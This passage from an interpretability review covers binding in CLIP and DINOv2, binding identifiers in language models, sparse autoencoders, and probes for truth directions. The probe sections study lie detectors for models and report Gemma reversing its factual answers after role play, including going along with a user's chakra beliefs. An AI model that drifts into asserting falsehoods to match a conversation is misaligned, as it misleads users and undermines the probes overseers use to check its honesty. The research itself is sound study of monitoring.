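| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
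| Concept vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Subtracting the vectors of randomly chosen other concepts or objects did little damage, so the losses depend on subtracting the right ones.

The probes for concepts are linear, which explains the apparent paradox in the second row that red cubes can still be detected when red cannot. Subtracting the average effect of red leaves only its interactions with each shape, and these average to roughly zero across shapes. A linear probe for red then has no signal shared by red cubes and red balls to detect, but a probe for red cubes can still use the interaction between red and cube. The experiment therefore removes the reusable form of colour but not all information about it, since a decoder could recover the colour by first identifying the object.

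It also shows that CLIP has both forms, with a colour direction shared by all shapes and a further component specific to each combination of colour and shape. Some of this doesn't depend on training, since probes recognised objects with 71% accuracy from the embeddings of an untrained image encoder.

### Predicting objects that a fitted model has not seen

If the interactions between colour and shape follow a rule, someone who knew how CLIP represents green balls and red cubes could predict how it represents green cubes. If each combination has an arbitrary component, knowing how CLIP represents green balls and red cubes would not help predict that component for green cubes.

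Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. They varied the networks' size and trained them on scenes made from 10% to 90% of the possible objects. They then tested the networks on scenes made only from the remaining objects, and applied probes trained on the real embeddings to the predicted ones.

The probes recovered the concepts but not the objects. With the best settings, concept recognition was 97% for images and 100% for text, while object recognition was 17% and 21%. Two kinds of model based on decision trees did no better on objects. Object recognition was also low for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, reaching 10%.

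Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines concepts into objects by a complex rule that comes close to memorising each object. They suggest that this may explain why the two encoders disagree, since each could have memorised the objects in its own way. Koishigarina and colleagues had proposed a simpler reason, that CLIP's training seldom depends on binding and so does not push the encoders to align it. Both explanations could be true. The lack of training pressure would explain why the encoders disagree even on familiar objects, and aligning them on some objects might not help with others if they have no simple rule for combining concepts.

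The failure to predict objects is also weaker evidence for images than for text. CLEVR has 24 objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, so a fitted network has few examples to learn from, and even an encoder that follows a simple rule might be hard to imitate.

### Models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues trained their own models to find out whether any embedding model can learn such a rule. Each model had two transformers, one for scenes and one for queries, with about 20 million parameters each. The scenes were lists of symbols for one or two objects, and each object had two or three attributes with up to 50 possible values. The training scenes included only a fraction of the possible objects, and the test scenes included none of the objects used in training. The hardest wrong answers in the test came from swapping attributes between the two objects in a scene.

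Object recognition started near the level of a bag of concepts and rose steeply once training covered enough of the objects.

| Possible objects | Share needed in training for high accuracy | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
| 125,000 | 30 to 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

In the largest case, accuracy went from below chance at 30% coverage to nearly perfect at 40%. Concept recognition generalised with much less data. Small fitted networks could also predict these models' embeddings of unseen objects, but not CLIP's. Results were similar when the scene encoder received pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy and overlapping ones.

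Uselis and colleagues then asked which formula best describes the rule. Let the first object have colour $a_1$ and shape $b_1$, and the second $a_2$ and $b_2$. The additive formula is the bag of concepts:

$$u_{a_1}+u_{b_1}+u_{a_2}+u_{b_2}$$

A second formula adds a product for each object:

$$\cdots\;+\;v_{a_1}\odot v_{b_1}\;+\;w_{a_2}\odot w_{b_2}$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, which gives another vector instead of the table that a tensor product gives. The vectors $v$ apply to the first object in the list and $w$ to the second. A third formula, the global product, multiplies all four vectors together instead:

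$$\cdots\;+\;v_{a_1}\odot v_{b_1}\odot w_{a_2}\odot w_{b_2}$$

All three predicted the concepts in scenes with unseen objects. Only the formulas with products predicted the objects, and the global product did best.

Multiplying each object's colour and shape vectors element by element, then adding the results, can distinguish scenes that addition alone cannot. Suppose that red is (2, 1), blue is (1, 2), cube is (4, 1) and ball is (1, 4), with the same vectors for both positions. Adding all four gives (8, 8) for both a red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball. With multiplication, a red cube is (8, 1) and a blue ball is (1, 8), which add up to (9, 9). A blue cube is (4, 2) and a red ball is (2, 4), which add up to (6, 6).

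The products also let the model represent new combinations of colour and shape. If it has learned from green balls that green is (3, 1), it can represent a green cube as (12, 1) without having seen one. With fifty colours and fifty shapes, it needs 100 vectors to represent all 2,500 objects, whereas a model that gives each object an arbitrary component has to see every one.

In this example, changing red to blue halves the first entry and doubles the second for both the cube and the ball. The change shifts the cube by (−4, 1) and the ball by (−1, 4), so colour would appear to depend on the object in a test for a common shift. Colour is still a reusable attribute because it multiplies the entries by the same factors for every shape, but no single steering vector could represent it.

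The global product needs separate vectors for the two positions because multiplication, like addition, ignores order. If each attribute had the same vector in both positions, the product of red, cube, blue and ball would be the same for either pairing. The best-fitting formula therefore reuses the vector for red across shapes but not across positions. Separate position vectors would not be enough without multiplication, at least for a linear readout. The two orders of "red cube, blue ball" together contain the same attributes in the same positions as the two orders of "blue cube, red ball", so a linear readout of a sum would give "red cube" the same score for both pairings when averaged over the two orders.

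Across about 500 models with different settings, the global product best predicted the embeddings of the models that best recognised unseen objects. This is a correlation, and the global product may only approximate what the networks compute. For CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered concepts but almost no objects.

These experiments show that a single vector can support binding that extends to new objects. They do not establish that broader coverage would fix CLIP, because Uselis and colleagues also rewarded binding directly by training their models on queries for whole objects, with swapped objects among the wrong answers. All the scenes in the main experiments are synthetic, since no known collection of real pictures contains every combination of attributes. A rule counts as complex here if a particular kind of fitted model fails to learn it. The length of the shortest program that computes the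 rule would be an absolute measure, but no procedure can calculate that in general.

### Measuring binding in bits

Accuracy depends on how many objects a scene contains and how many wrong answers the test allows. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Let $O$ be a list that records, for every possible object, whether it is in the scene, and let $Z$ be the representation. Binding information is the mutual information between them:

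$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, for someone who has not seen the scene, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation. Some of this information is only about attributes, since learning that nothing is green rules out a green cube. If $F$ lists which attributes are present, the binding information beyond attributes is

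$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

A probe's prediction error gives an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe can only raise the estimate of $I(O;Z)$.

Their main test used pictures with 18 objects each, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. In the test set, $H(O)$ was 39.9 bits and $H(F)$ was 7.0 bits. They first examined the vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise the whole image.

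| Probe for objects | Binding information | Beyond attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |

A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, recovered nearly as much as a deep network with many more parameters. This suggests that most of the decodable binding is multiplicative. However, the linear probe's figure of 0.3 bits overstates the contrast, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the attribute information that a *quadratic* probe had found. If we instead subtract the 2.6 bits of attribute information that their linear probe found, the linear figure rises to 3.1 bits, which is still only a quarter of the quadratic one.

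They also built a quadratic probe with one projection for each colour, regardless of shape, and one for each shape, regardless of colour. It scored an object by the inner product of the two. This probe recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the unrestricted quadratic probe, with a sixth of the parameters. So reusable detectors for single attributes, such as red or cube, can recover most of the information that the unrestricted probe recovers. However, every object in the test had appeared in training, and only the combinations of objects were new. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same detectors would work for a colour and shape that never occurred together in training. CLIP and DINOv2 failed on such pairs in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues.

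Linear probes did far better in scenes with two objects. Crowding is probably the reason, since Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of their linear probes for CLIP images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. If a crowded scene were exactly the sum of 64 linearly independent object vectors, each multiplied by 1 or 0, a linear probe could identify every object perfectly. Sums of object vectors must therefore describe these crowded scenes less well than scenes with two or three objects.

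DINOv2 also computes a separate vector for each patch of the image. A probe that could select among these vectors recovered 92.2% of the binding information, and it usually selected the patch containing the object in question. So most of the loss occurs when the network represents all 18 objects in one vector.

CLIP did at least as well as DINOv2 overall. Huang and colleagues compared the models using summary vectors combined with the average of the patches. For coloured shapes, they estimated that CLIP had 47.7% of the binding information beyond attributes and DINOv2 had 41.8%. On natural photographs, CLIP was ahead on one selection of attributes and behind on another. A model can therefore contain about as much binding information as another model and still choose captions at random.

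### Whether an attribute shifts different objects alike

A more direct test of context-independence is to change an attribute and see whether every object's vector moves in the same direction. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFCZSL*, did this with MIT-States, a collection of about 54,000 photographs with labels such as "ripe banana". They averaged the embeddings of all pictures with the same label and scaled each average to length 1. For two attributes $a_1$ and $a_2$ and an object $o$ that occurs with both, the shift is

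$$d_o=f(a_1,o)-f(a_2,o)$$

The pair's consistency is the average cosine similarity between the shifts for different objects, much like the parallelism score in the monkey experiment.

Tian and colleagues compared CLIP with features from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise. The mean consistency was 0.189 for CLIP and 0.201 for the diffusion features, and the highest values for any pair of attributes were 0.46 and 0.57, respectively. If all shifts are equally long and each consists of a common part and a part specific to the object, all at right angles, then the cosine similarity equals the common part's share of the squared length. Under these assumptions, in both models, about a fifth of an attribute's effect, measured by squared length, is the same for all objects.

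This is probably an underestimate. Some labels may have few photographs, and chance differences between small groups of photographs would add to the object-specific part. Words such as "ripe" can also refer to different visible changes in different fruits, and no network should represent those different changes by the same shift. A low score could therefore be due to either the network or the vocabulary.

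Tian and colleagues interpret the difference between the models as evidence that diffusion features represent attributes more consistently. However, the difference is only 0.012, and their extraction procedure gives the diffusion model a text prompt naming the attribute and object along with the picture, while CLIP's image encoder receives no text. The word "ripe" could therefore contribute a similar shift for every fruit, whatever the picture showed.

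### Binding identifiers in language models

A language model has an advantage over an embedding model because it keeps a separate activation vector for every token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how language models use these vectors. They told a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked it which city Bob lives in.

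They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a vector that it adds to both members. For the $k$-th pair, with person $e$ and country $a$, the activations are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose identifier matches his. France contributes the same vector $f_A$ whoever lives there, and a separate term encodes who lives there.

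If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the facts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, so that the names and countries cancelled out. They added this difference to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

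The identifiers seem to be largely independent of the subject matter. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers in a task with three people and three countries. Accuracy was 88% with identifiers from the same task, 80% with those from a task about fruit, and 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47% with those from short biographies. Chance was 33%.

This form of binding is purely additive, but it works only because the vectors stay separate. If we added up the four vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, the sum would contain both pairs of identifiers and all four names, and it would be the same whichever country each person was paired with. An embedding model has to combine everything into one vector in this way, so it needs interactions between colour and shape. A language model can leave $f_A$ unchanged because it keeps the vectors separate.

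Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model linked the two members of a pair directly instead of using identifiers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by a pair's place in the sequence works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, the models also use the word in the question to find its partner or follow a direct pointer to the answer. Experiments with two or three pairs, like those of Feng and Steinhardt, could hardly show this because their lists have almost no middle.

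## Factuality over the course of a conversation

Binding identifiers help a language model distinguish Alice from Bob over a few sentences. A conversation can run to thousands of words, and the model may be playing a different role by the end, so its features may no longer mean the same thing. Such a change would matter especially for features that represent truth. If a model represented true and false statements along the same direction in every context, a probe could detect when it says things that it represents as false.

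### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that large language models have a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the activation vector at the end of short factual statements. Probes trained on statements about one subject often worked on another. Burns and colleagues had already proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives consistent readings when the same question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".

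In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that two early kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search, failed on changes as simple as negating a statement. They also objected that truth correlates with other properties in the training data. For example, true statements are more widely believed than false ones, so a probe that detected widely believed statements would look just as good as one that detected truth.

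A statement's position along the truth direction also depends on the surrounding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three probing methods to four models and placed statements after different contexts. Context that supported or contradicted a statement moved it along the direction, as it should, but irrelevant context also moved it considerably. Shifting a premise along the direction partly shifted related statements too, so the models seem to use the direction when they relate one statement to another.

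### The same questions after a role play

Lampinen and colleagues (January 2026) tracked truth directions over the course of conversations, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model with 27 billion parameters. They used a set of yes/no questions, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They appended each question to a context, once with the factual answer and once with the non-factual one, and recorded the activation vector at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression (a linear probe whose score is the log-odds of a label) to distinguish factual from non-factual answers using these vectors.

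The margin for a question is the difference between the probe's scores for its two answers, where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset and $h$ is an answer's activation vector:

$$\text{margin}=\big(w^\top h_{\text{factual}}+b\big)-\big(w^\top h_{\text{non-factual}}+b\big)=w^\top\big(h_{\text{factual}}-h_{\text{non-factual}}\big)$$

A positive margin means the direction ranks the factual answer higher. A context that lowers both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, so a general drift towards "non-factual" can't make the margin negative.

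As a first control, the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each true answer. The model's replies then included the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After a few such exchanges, the margins turned negative. The probe, fitted in an empty context, had apparently learned something closer to whether an answer fits the context than to whether it is true. So Lampinen and colleagues refitted it on questions from both contexts, labelled by their true answers, so that the new direction had to separate true answers from false ones regardless of which the model was going to give.

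The refitted direction still failed in long role-play conversations. In one, the model began describing itself as conscious, and in another it went along with a user's ideas about chakras. The margins stayed positive throughout on generic questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, where the direction ranked the non-factual answers above the factual ones. The original direction gave similar results.

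The answers that the model itself gave are a separate measurement:

| Questions about | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 0% on chakras means that the model reversed its answers, and a loss of information alone would not have done that. The consciousness result is more mixed, since the model still gave over a third of the answers that the researchers counted as correct. (What counts as correct is also more contestable there than for the Fortune 500.)

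In these tests Gemma only read a script in which its own name replaced the original speaker's. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margins reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margins switched back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margins back towards the facts, but not above chance.

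Stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5, write the stories, then edited them into conversations in which Gemma appeared to have written them at a user's request. After science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun, Gemma's representations of related facts hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma gaining consciousness changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the role play did. Its subject was similar to the role play's, so subject alone cannot explain the reversal.

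The reversal also seems to depend on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change on the topic questions, perhaps because it follows long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reversed on opposite day. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even in an empty context, so there was no stable baseline for measuring change in the longer conversations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the reversal appeared as soon as factuality became reliably decodable, around layer 24 to 26, and persisted in later layers.

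Contrast-consistent search did worse than the labelled probes. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a conversation, many of the directions from those 70 runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

They also tried steering with a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether "yes" was the right reply. Adding this vector made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty context, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. On consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. The earlier failures of steering came from prompts that differed in many ways, whereas here the same vector had opposite effects on the same questions.

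Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only a few conversations and a narrow range of concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. The margins come from activations after the answer, so they can't show what caused it. The steering experiment doesn't show this either, because it used a different direction at a different position. Asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing. Nobody has yet traced the mechanism behind the reversal.

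### What the direction encoded in the first place

The reversal may occur because the direction changes meaning, from truth in an empty context to falsehood on this topic after the role play. Alternatively, the direction may always have encoded something relative, such as what the current speaker would assert, and researchers called it truth because the two coincide when nobody is playing a part. Similarly, the representation of an Othello disc's colour seemed to change every turn until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours".

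Take a question about chakras to which the correct answer is "no":

| Context | Answer | True | Current speaker would assert it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | yes | yes | higher |
| Empty | Yes | no | no | lower |
| After the role play | No | yes | no | lower |
| After the role play | Yes | no | yes | higher |

The score matches the fourth column in every row and the third in only two. Opposite day complicates this, because the refitted direction ranked the true answer higher even when the model was about to give the false one. But a person playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so the refitted direction may encode what the current speaker believes, whether or not the speaker says it.

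The generic questions are the best evidence for the second reading. A believer in chakras still thinks that the Fortune 500 companies are American, so a direction for the speaker's beliefs should reverse on chakras but not on companies, which is what happened. The first reading would require the direction to mean truth for companies and falsehood for chakras at the same point in the same conversation. The second reading also explains why the direction swings in the argument between two copies, and why stories have a weak effect, since an author doesn't have to believe the plot.

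A direction with a constant meaning could also produce the steering result, even though that result looks like better evidence for the first reading. Suppose a model playing opposite day first works out whether a claim is true and then says the reverse of what it found. Steering its representation towards "true" should make it say "no". A conversation that led the model to answer in a similarly contrary way would reverse the effect of steering without changing what the direction encodes.

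An experimenter could separate the readings with many conversations in which truth and the speaker's beliefs vary independently. Some speakers would be right about chakras and wrong about astrology, and others the reverse. The experimenter would train one probe to predict truth and another to predict the speaker's beliefs, then test both on new speakers and new topics. If the belief probe transferred with a constant sign, the second reading would be right. If neither probe transferred, but a new probe trained within each conversation worked, the encoding itself would be changing. If both transferred, the model would hold a record of the facts alongside the role.

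Data like those Lampinen and colleagues collected would allow an easier check. After the consciousness conversation, the model still gave the factual answer to over a third of the questions. If the direction tracks the speaker's answers, the margins should have stayed positive on those questions and turned negative on the rest.

### Probes and personas

Two studies of personas come close to the larger experiment, though they seem at first to disagree. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and other historical characters. They compared statements now known to be false that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with equally false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements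 from Marks and Tegmark's data.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a system prompt hardly changed the model's representation of truth, even though it made the model identify as the character every time. The prompt did have some effect in the expected direction. Relative to the model without the persona, falsehoods that the character would have believed scored better than falsehoods that the character would have rejected, and this held for all 15 characters. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers had little more effect, raising the believed falsehoods by 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

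The truth direction partly followed the character in this experiment, but falsehoods did not come to look true. The length of the conversation and the difference in models are more likely reasons than the placement of the statements in the user's turn, where the character wasn't asserting them. Moving the statements to the model's own turn did not change the results significantly. The character here was assigned by a system prompt, whereas in the role-play conversations the model had already argued for its position over many turns.

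In the same study, fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned rotated its truth direction, and probes fitted before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation does not change the weights, but refitting the probes and comparing them in the same way would show whether it also rotates the direction.

The other study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), used answers that the models had generated themselves. It collected 8,916 responses from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, with 15 personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the simplest comparison, true answers always follow an ordinary prompt and false ones a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The study therefore also placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight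 existing probes it tested failed, especially in this second comparison.

They then built three data sets to find out what the probes had learned instead:

- In the first, examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, which made the false answer the more likely one.
- In the second, the system prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but might or might not voice it.
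- In the third, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three and also did best on the personas.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the second reading. While a model played a flat-earther, some direction still encoded that the earth is round, so the older probes had mixed truth with something else. The Nora test is especially relevant because it separates the truth from a character's beliefs even when the character doesn't state them, which the opposite-day test could not do. But each of these contexts is only a short prompt and one question. Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction also separated truth from obedience to an instruction, but it reversed after a long conversation.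 The obvious next experiment is to run the new probe on the chakras conversation.

### Words that acquire new neighbours

A context can also change what a word stands for. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words visited by a random walk on it. As the sequence grew longer, the average vectors for the words shifted until a plot of their first two principal components looked like the grid. When the researchers instead placed words on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the vectors for those two words were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

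Park and colleagues measured the change with the Dirichlet energy

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would also fall to zero if all the words had the same vector, but the words stayed distinct. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model became much better at naming a valid next word. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) attributes the rearrangement to a general bias of these models towards representations that vary gradually from one neighbour to the next.

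The results were different for the days of the week. When the experimenters put the days on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle of weekdays stayed in the first two principal components and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order. A probe for the usual order would therefore have kept working even though the predictions no longer followed it. Context can evidently add a representation without overwriting the old one, and the persona experiments suggest the same about truth.

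Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Belief or Circuitry?*, using sequences that mixed walks on two graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the model encoded both graphs at once in orthogonal subspaces. Replacing activations in late layers almost fully transferred the preference for one graph to another input, so the representation affects the next word.

The new structure seems to have little effect on anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2, and the grids appeared again. They then added examples of a simple rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked for the result from a new starting word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smallest grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some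 models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' representations reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk, so the new structure had not fully carried over to the second half of the prompt. The title of a follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), suggests that examples can lead models to use such representations, so the extent of the failure may depend on the task.

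### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

Reading a feature in the same way at every point in a text is built into sparse autoencoders. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, criticised a related assumption, that the features active at one token are independent of those active at another. The argument starts from the training objective. For every token $t$, an SAE pays for the error in rebuilding the activation vector and pays a penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ on the list of active features $z_t$. In Bayesian terms, such a penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability. The penalties for different tokens are added together, so the prior probabilities multiply:

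$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

A product of this form means the tokens are independent and have the same distribution, so the thousandth token should need no more features than the tenth.

Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a language model's activation vector, and that these vectors occupied more dimensions later in a text. They also proved that if an SAE is limited to too few features for the dimensions the data occupy, it must assign different sets of features to some neighbouring points.

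A prior is only a preference, however. An SAE feature for French can still fire on every word of a French paragraph, because the reconstruction error rewards it for doing so. What matters is how much structure the preference destroys in practice, and their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives some idea of this. It splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part:

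$$x_t\approx D z_{p,t}+D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable features $z_{p,t}$ from the preceding text, and an ordinary SAE finds the new features $z_{n,t}$ in the rest of the activation. Only the new features have to be sparse and independent over time.

This method rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard SAEs, and the predictable part captured things that standard SAEs largely missed. Its features stayed similar within an event in a story and changed between events. In chats, they separated the user's words from the assistant's, the kind of information about the speaker that the second reading of the truth results requires. They also recovered the grid of Park and colleagues. Editing them changed the predicted next word correctly for four of nine grid positions, which is a modest success, but no other features allowed such edits. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge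 that the independence of the new features is still an assumption, that the method worked less well in a late layer of Llama, and that it needs more causal tests.

The method also cannot represent a direction whose meaning changes during a conversation. Both parts use the same dictionary $D$, so although features can persist and depend on one another, each has a fixed direction at every token. Whether this limitation matters for the reversal of truth directions depends on which interpretation of the reversal is right. If the direction always encoded the speaker's beliefs, a fixed dictionary with the right features would be enough.

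Some changes over time fit a fixed map, in which activations move between regions but each region keeps its meaning. For example, Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B move among representations of happiness, fear and other emotions from one sentence of a story to the next.

### Directions that a prefix creates

A single sentence before an input is about the smallest context there is, and its effect can be measured directly. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same text $Q$ before each of 80 object names and recorded the change $m(Q\,\Vert\,p)-m(p)$, where $p$ is the object's name and $m$ is the last layer's activation vector at the last token. If the prefix changed every object's vector by the same amount, adding the average change to $m(p)$ would give exactly $m(Q\,\Vert\,p)$.

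The average shift only roughly approximated the effect of adding a prefix. For a prefix asking whether an object can be found in the desert, it removed 17% of the distance between the vectors without and with the prefix in Llama-3.1-8B, and 36% in Gemma-2-9B. For a longer prefix asking whether a prompt was malicious, tested on 1,800 prompts, the figures were 3% and 10%. Most of a prefix's effect at the layer tested therefore depends on the input that follows it.

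In one prefix, Bob "rode a desert animal in Egypt", so a camel fits but a lizard does not. LeVi and colleagues derived a direction for each prefix by comparing the objects that the model accepted with those it rejected. In Llama, the Bob and desert directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.04, although the Bob prefix mentions the desert. Random directions would also be nearly at right angles, but this method does not produce right angles by default, since the desert and ocean directions in the same model had a similarity of 0.43. In Gemma, the Bob and desert directions overlapped considerably, with a similarity of 0.47.

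Each direction also predicted how the model classified objects left out when that direction was computed. The desert direction also separated the camel from the lizard, so LeVi and colleagues don't claim that only the Bob direction captures that distinction. They found that a prefix can create a direction that one would not expect from the concepts named in the prefix, at least in one of two models.

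Adding these directions to the activations changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes" for 11 or 12 of 12 neutral objects, such as a piano, when the question had the format used to find the directions. When the model wrote freely about neutral objects, the same directions added at most two mentions of the concept across 12 prompts.

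## Dictionaries of features learned by sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns its dictionary from activation vectors alone, so researchers don't have to choose an attribute in advance, as they did to find the desert direction. If networks build their activations from a fixed set of reusable parts, SAEs should find the same parts however they are trained, and each part should be active wherever its attribute occurs. Neither is reliably true of the SAEs trained so far, and researchers disagree on whether this is because of how networks represent attributes or because of flaws in the SAEs.

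### How a dictionary can be larger than the space

The smallest example of superposition has three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose we also use these directions as probes. When only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer. When the first two are active, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right features are still detected, but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and all three readings are zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, a property called sparsity.

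Garg and colleagues proved that about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to read $m$ features to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$, if at most $k$ are active at once. Their construction gives the features random directions that are close enough to perpendicular that each active feature changes the reading of any other feature by less than $\varepsilon/k$, and all $k$ together change it by less than $\varepsilon$. Squaring the number of stored features only doubles the required dimensions, but doubling the number active at once quadruples them. A layer can therefore store a very large number of features if only a few are active at a time. They also showed that giving each probe an offset and a non-linear output hardly increases the number of features that can be stored.

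An SAE reads its features with probes of just this kind. If $h$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries, the encoder computes the strengths $z$ of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from being negative, typically by replacing negative values with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction for reading a feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

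$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(z)$$

where $S$ penalises active features, for example by adding up their strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero. The researcher has to choose the number of features and the degree of sparsity, and nothing in the network says what either should be.

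An SAE's decoder is the additive model with learned directions. Whenever a feature for red is active, it adds a multiple of the same vector, so that much context-independence is built into every SAE. Researchers can use data to test whether the feature is active for all red things or only some of them.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

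Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the others.

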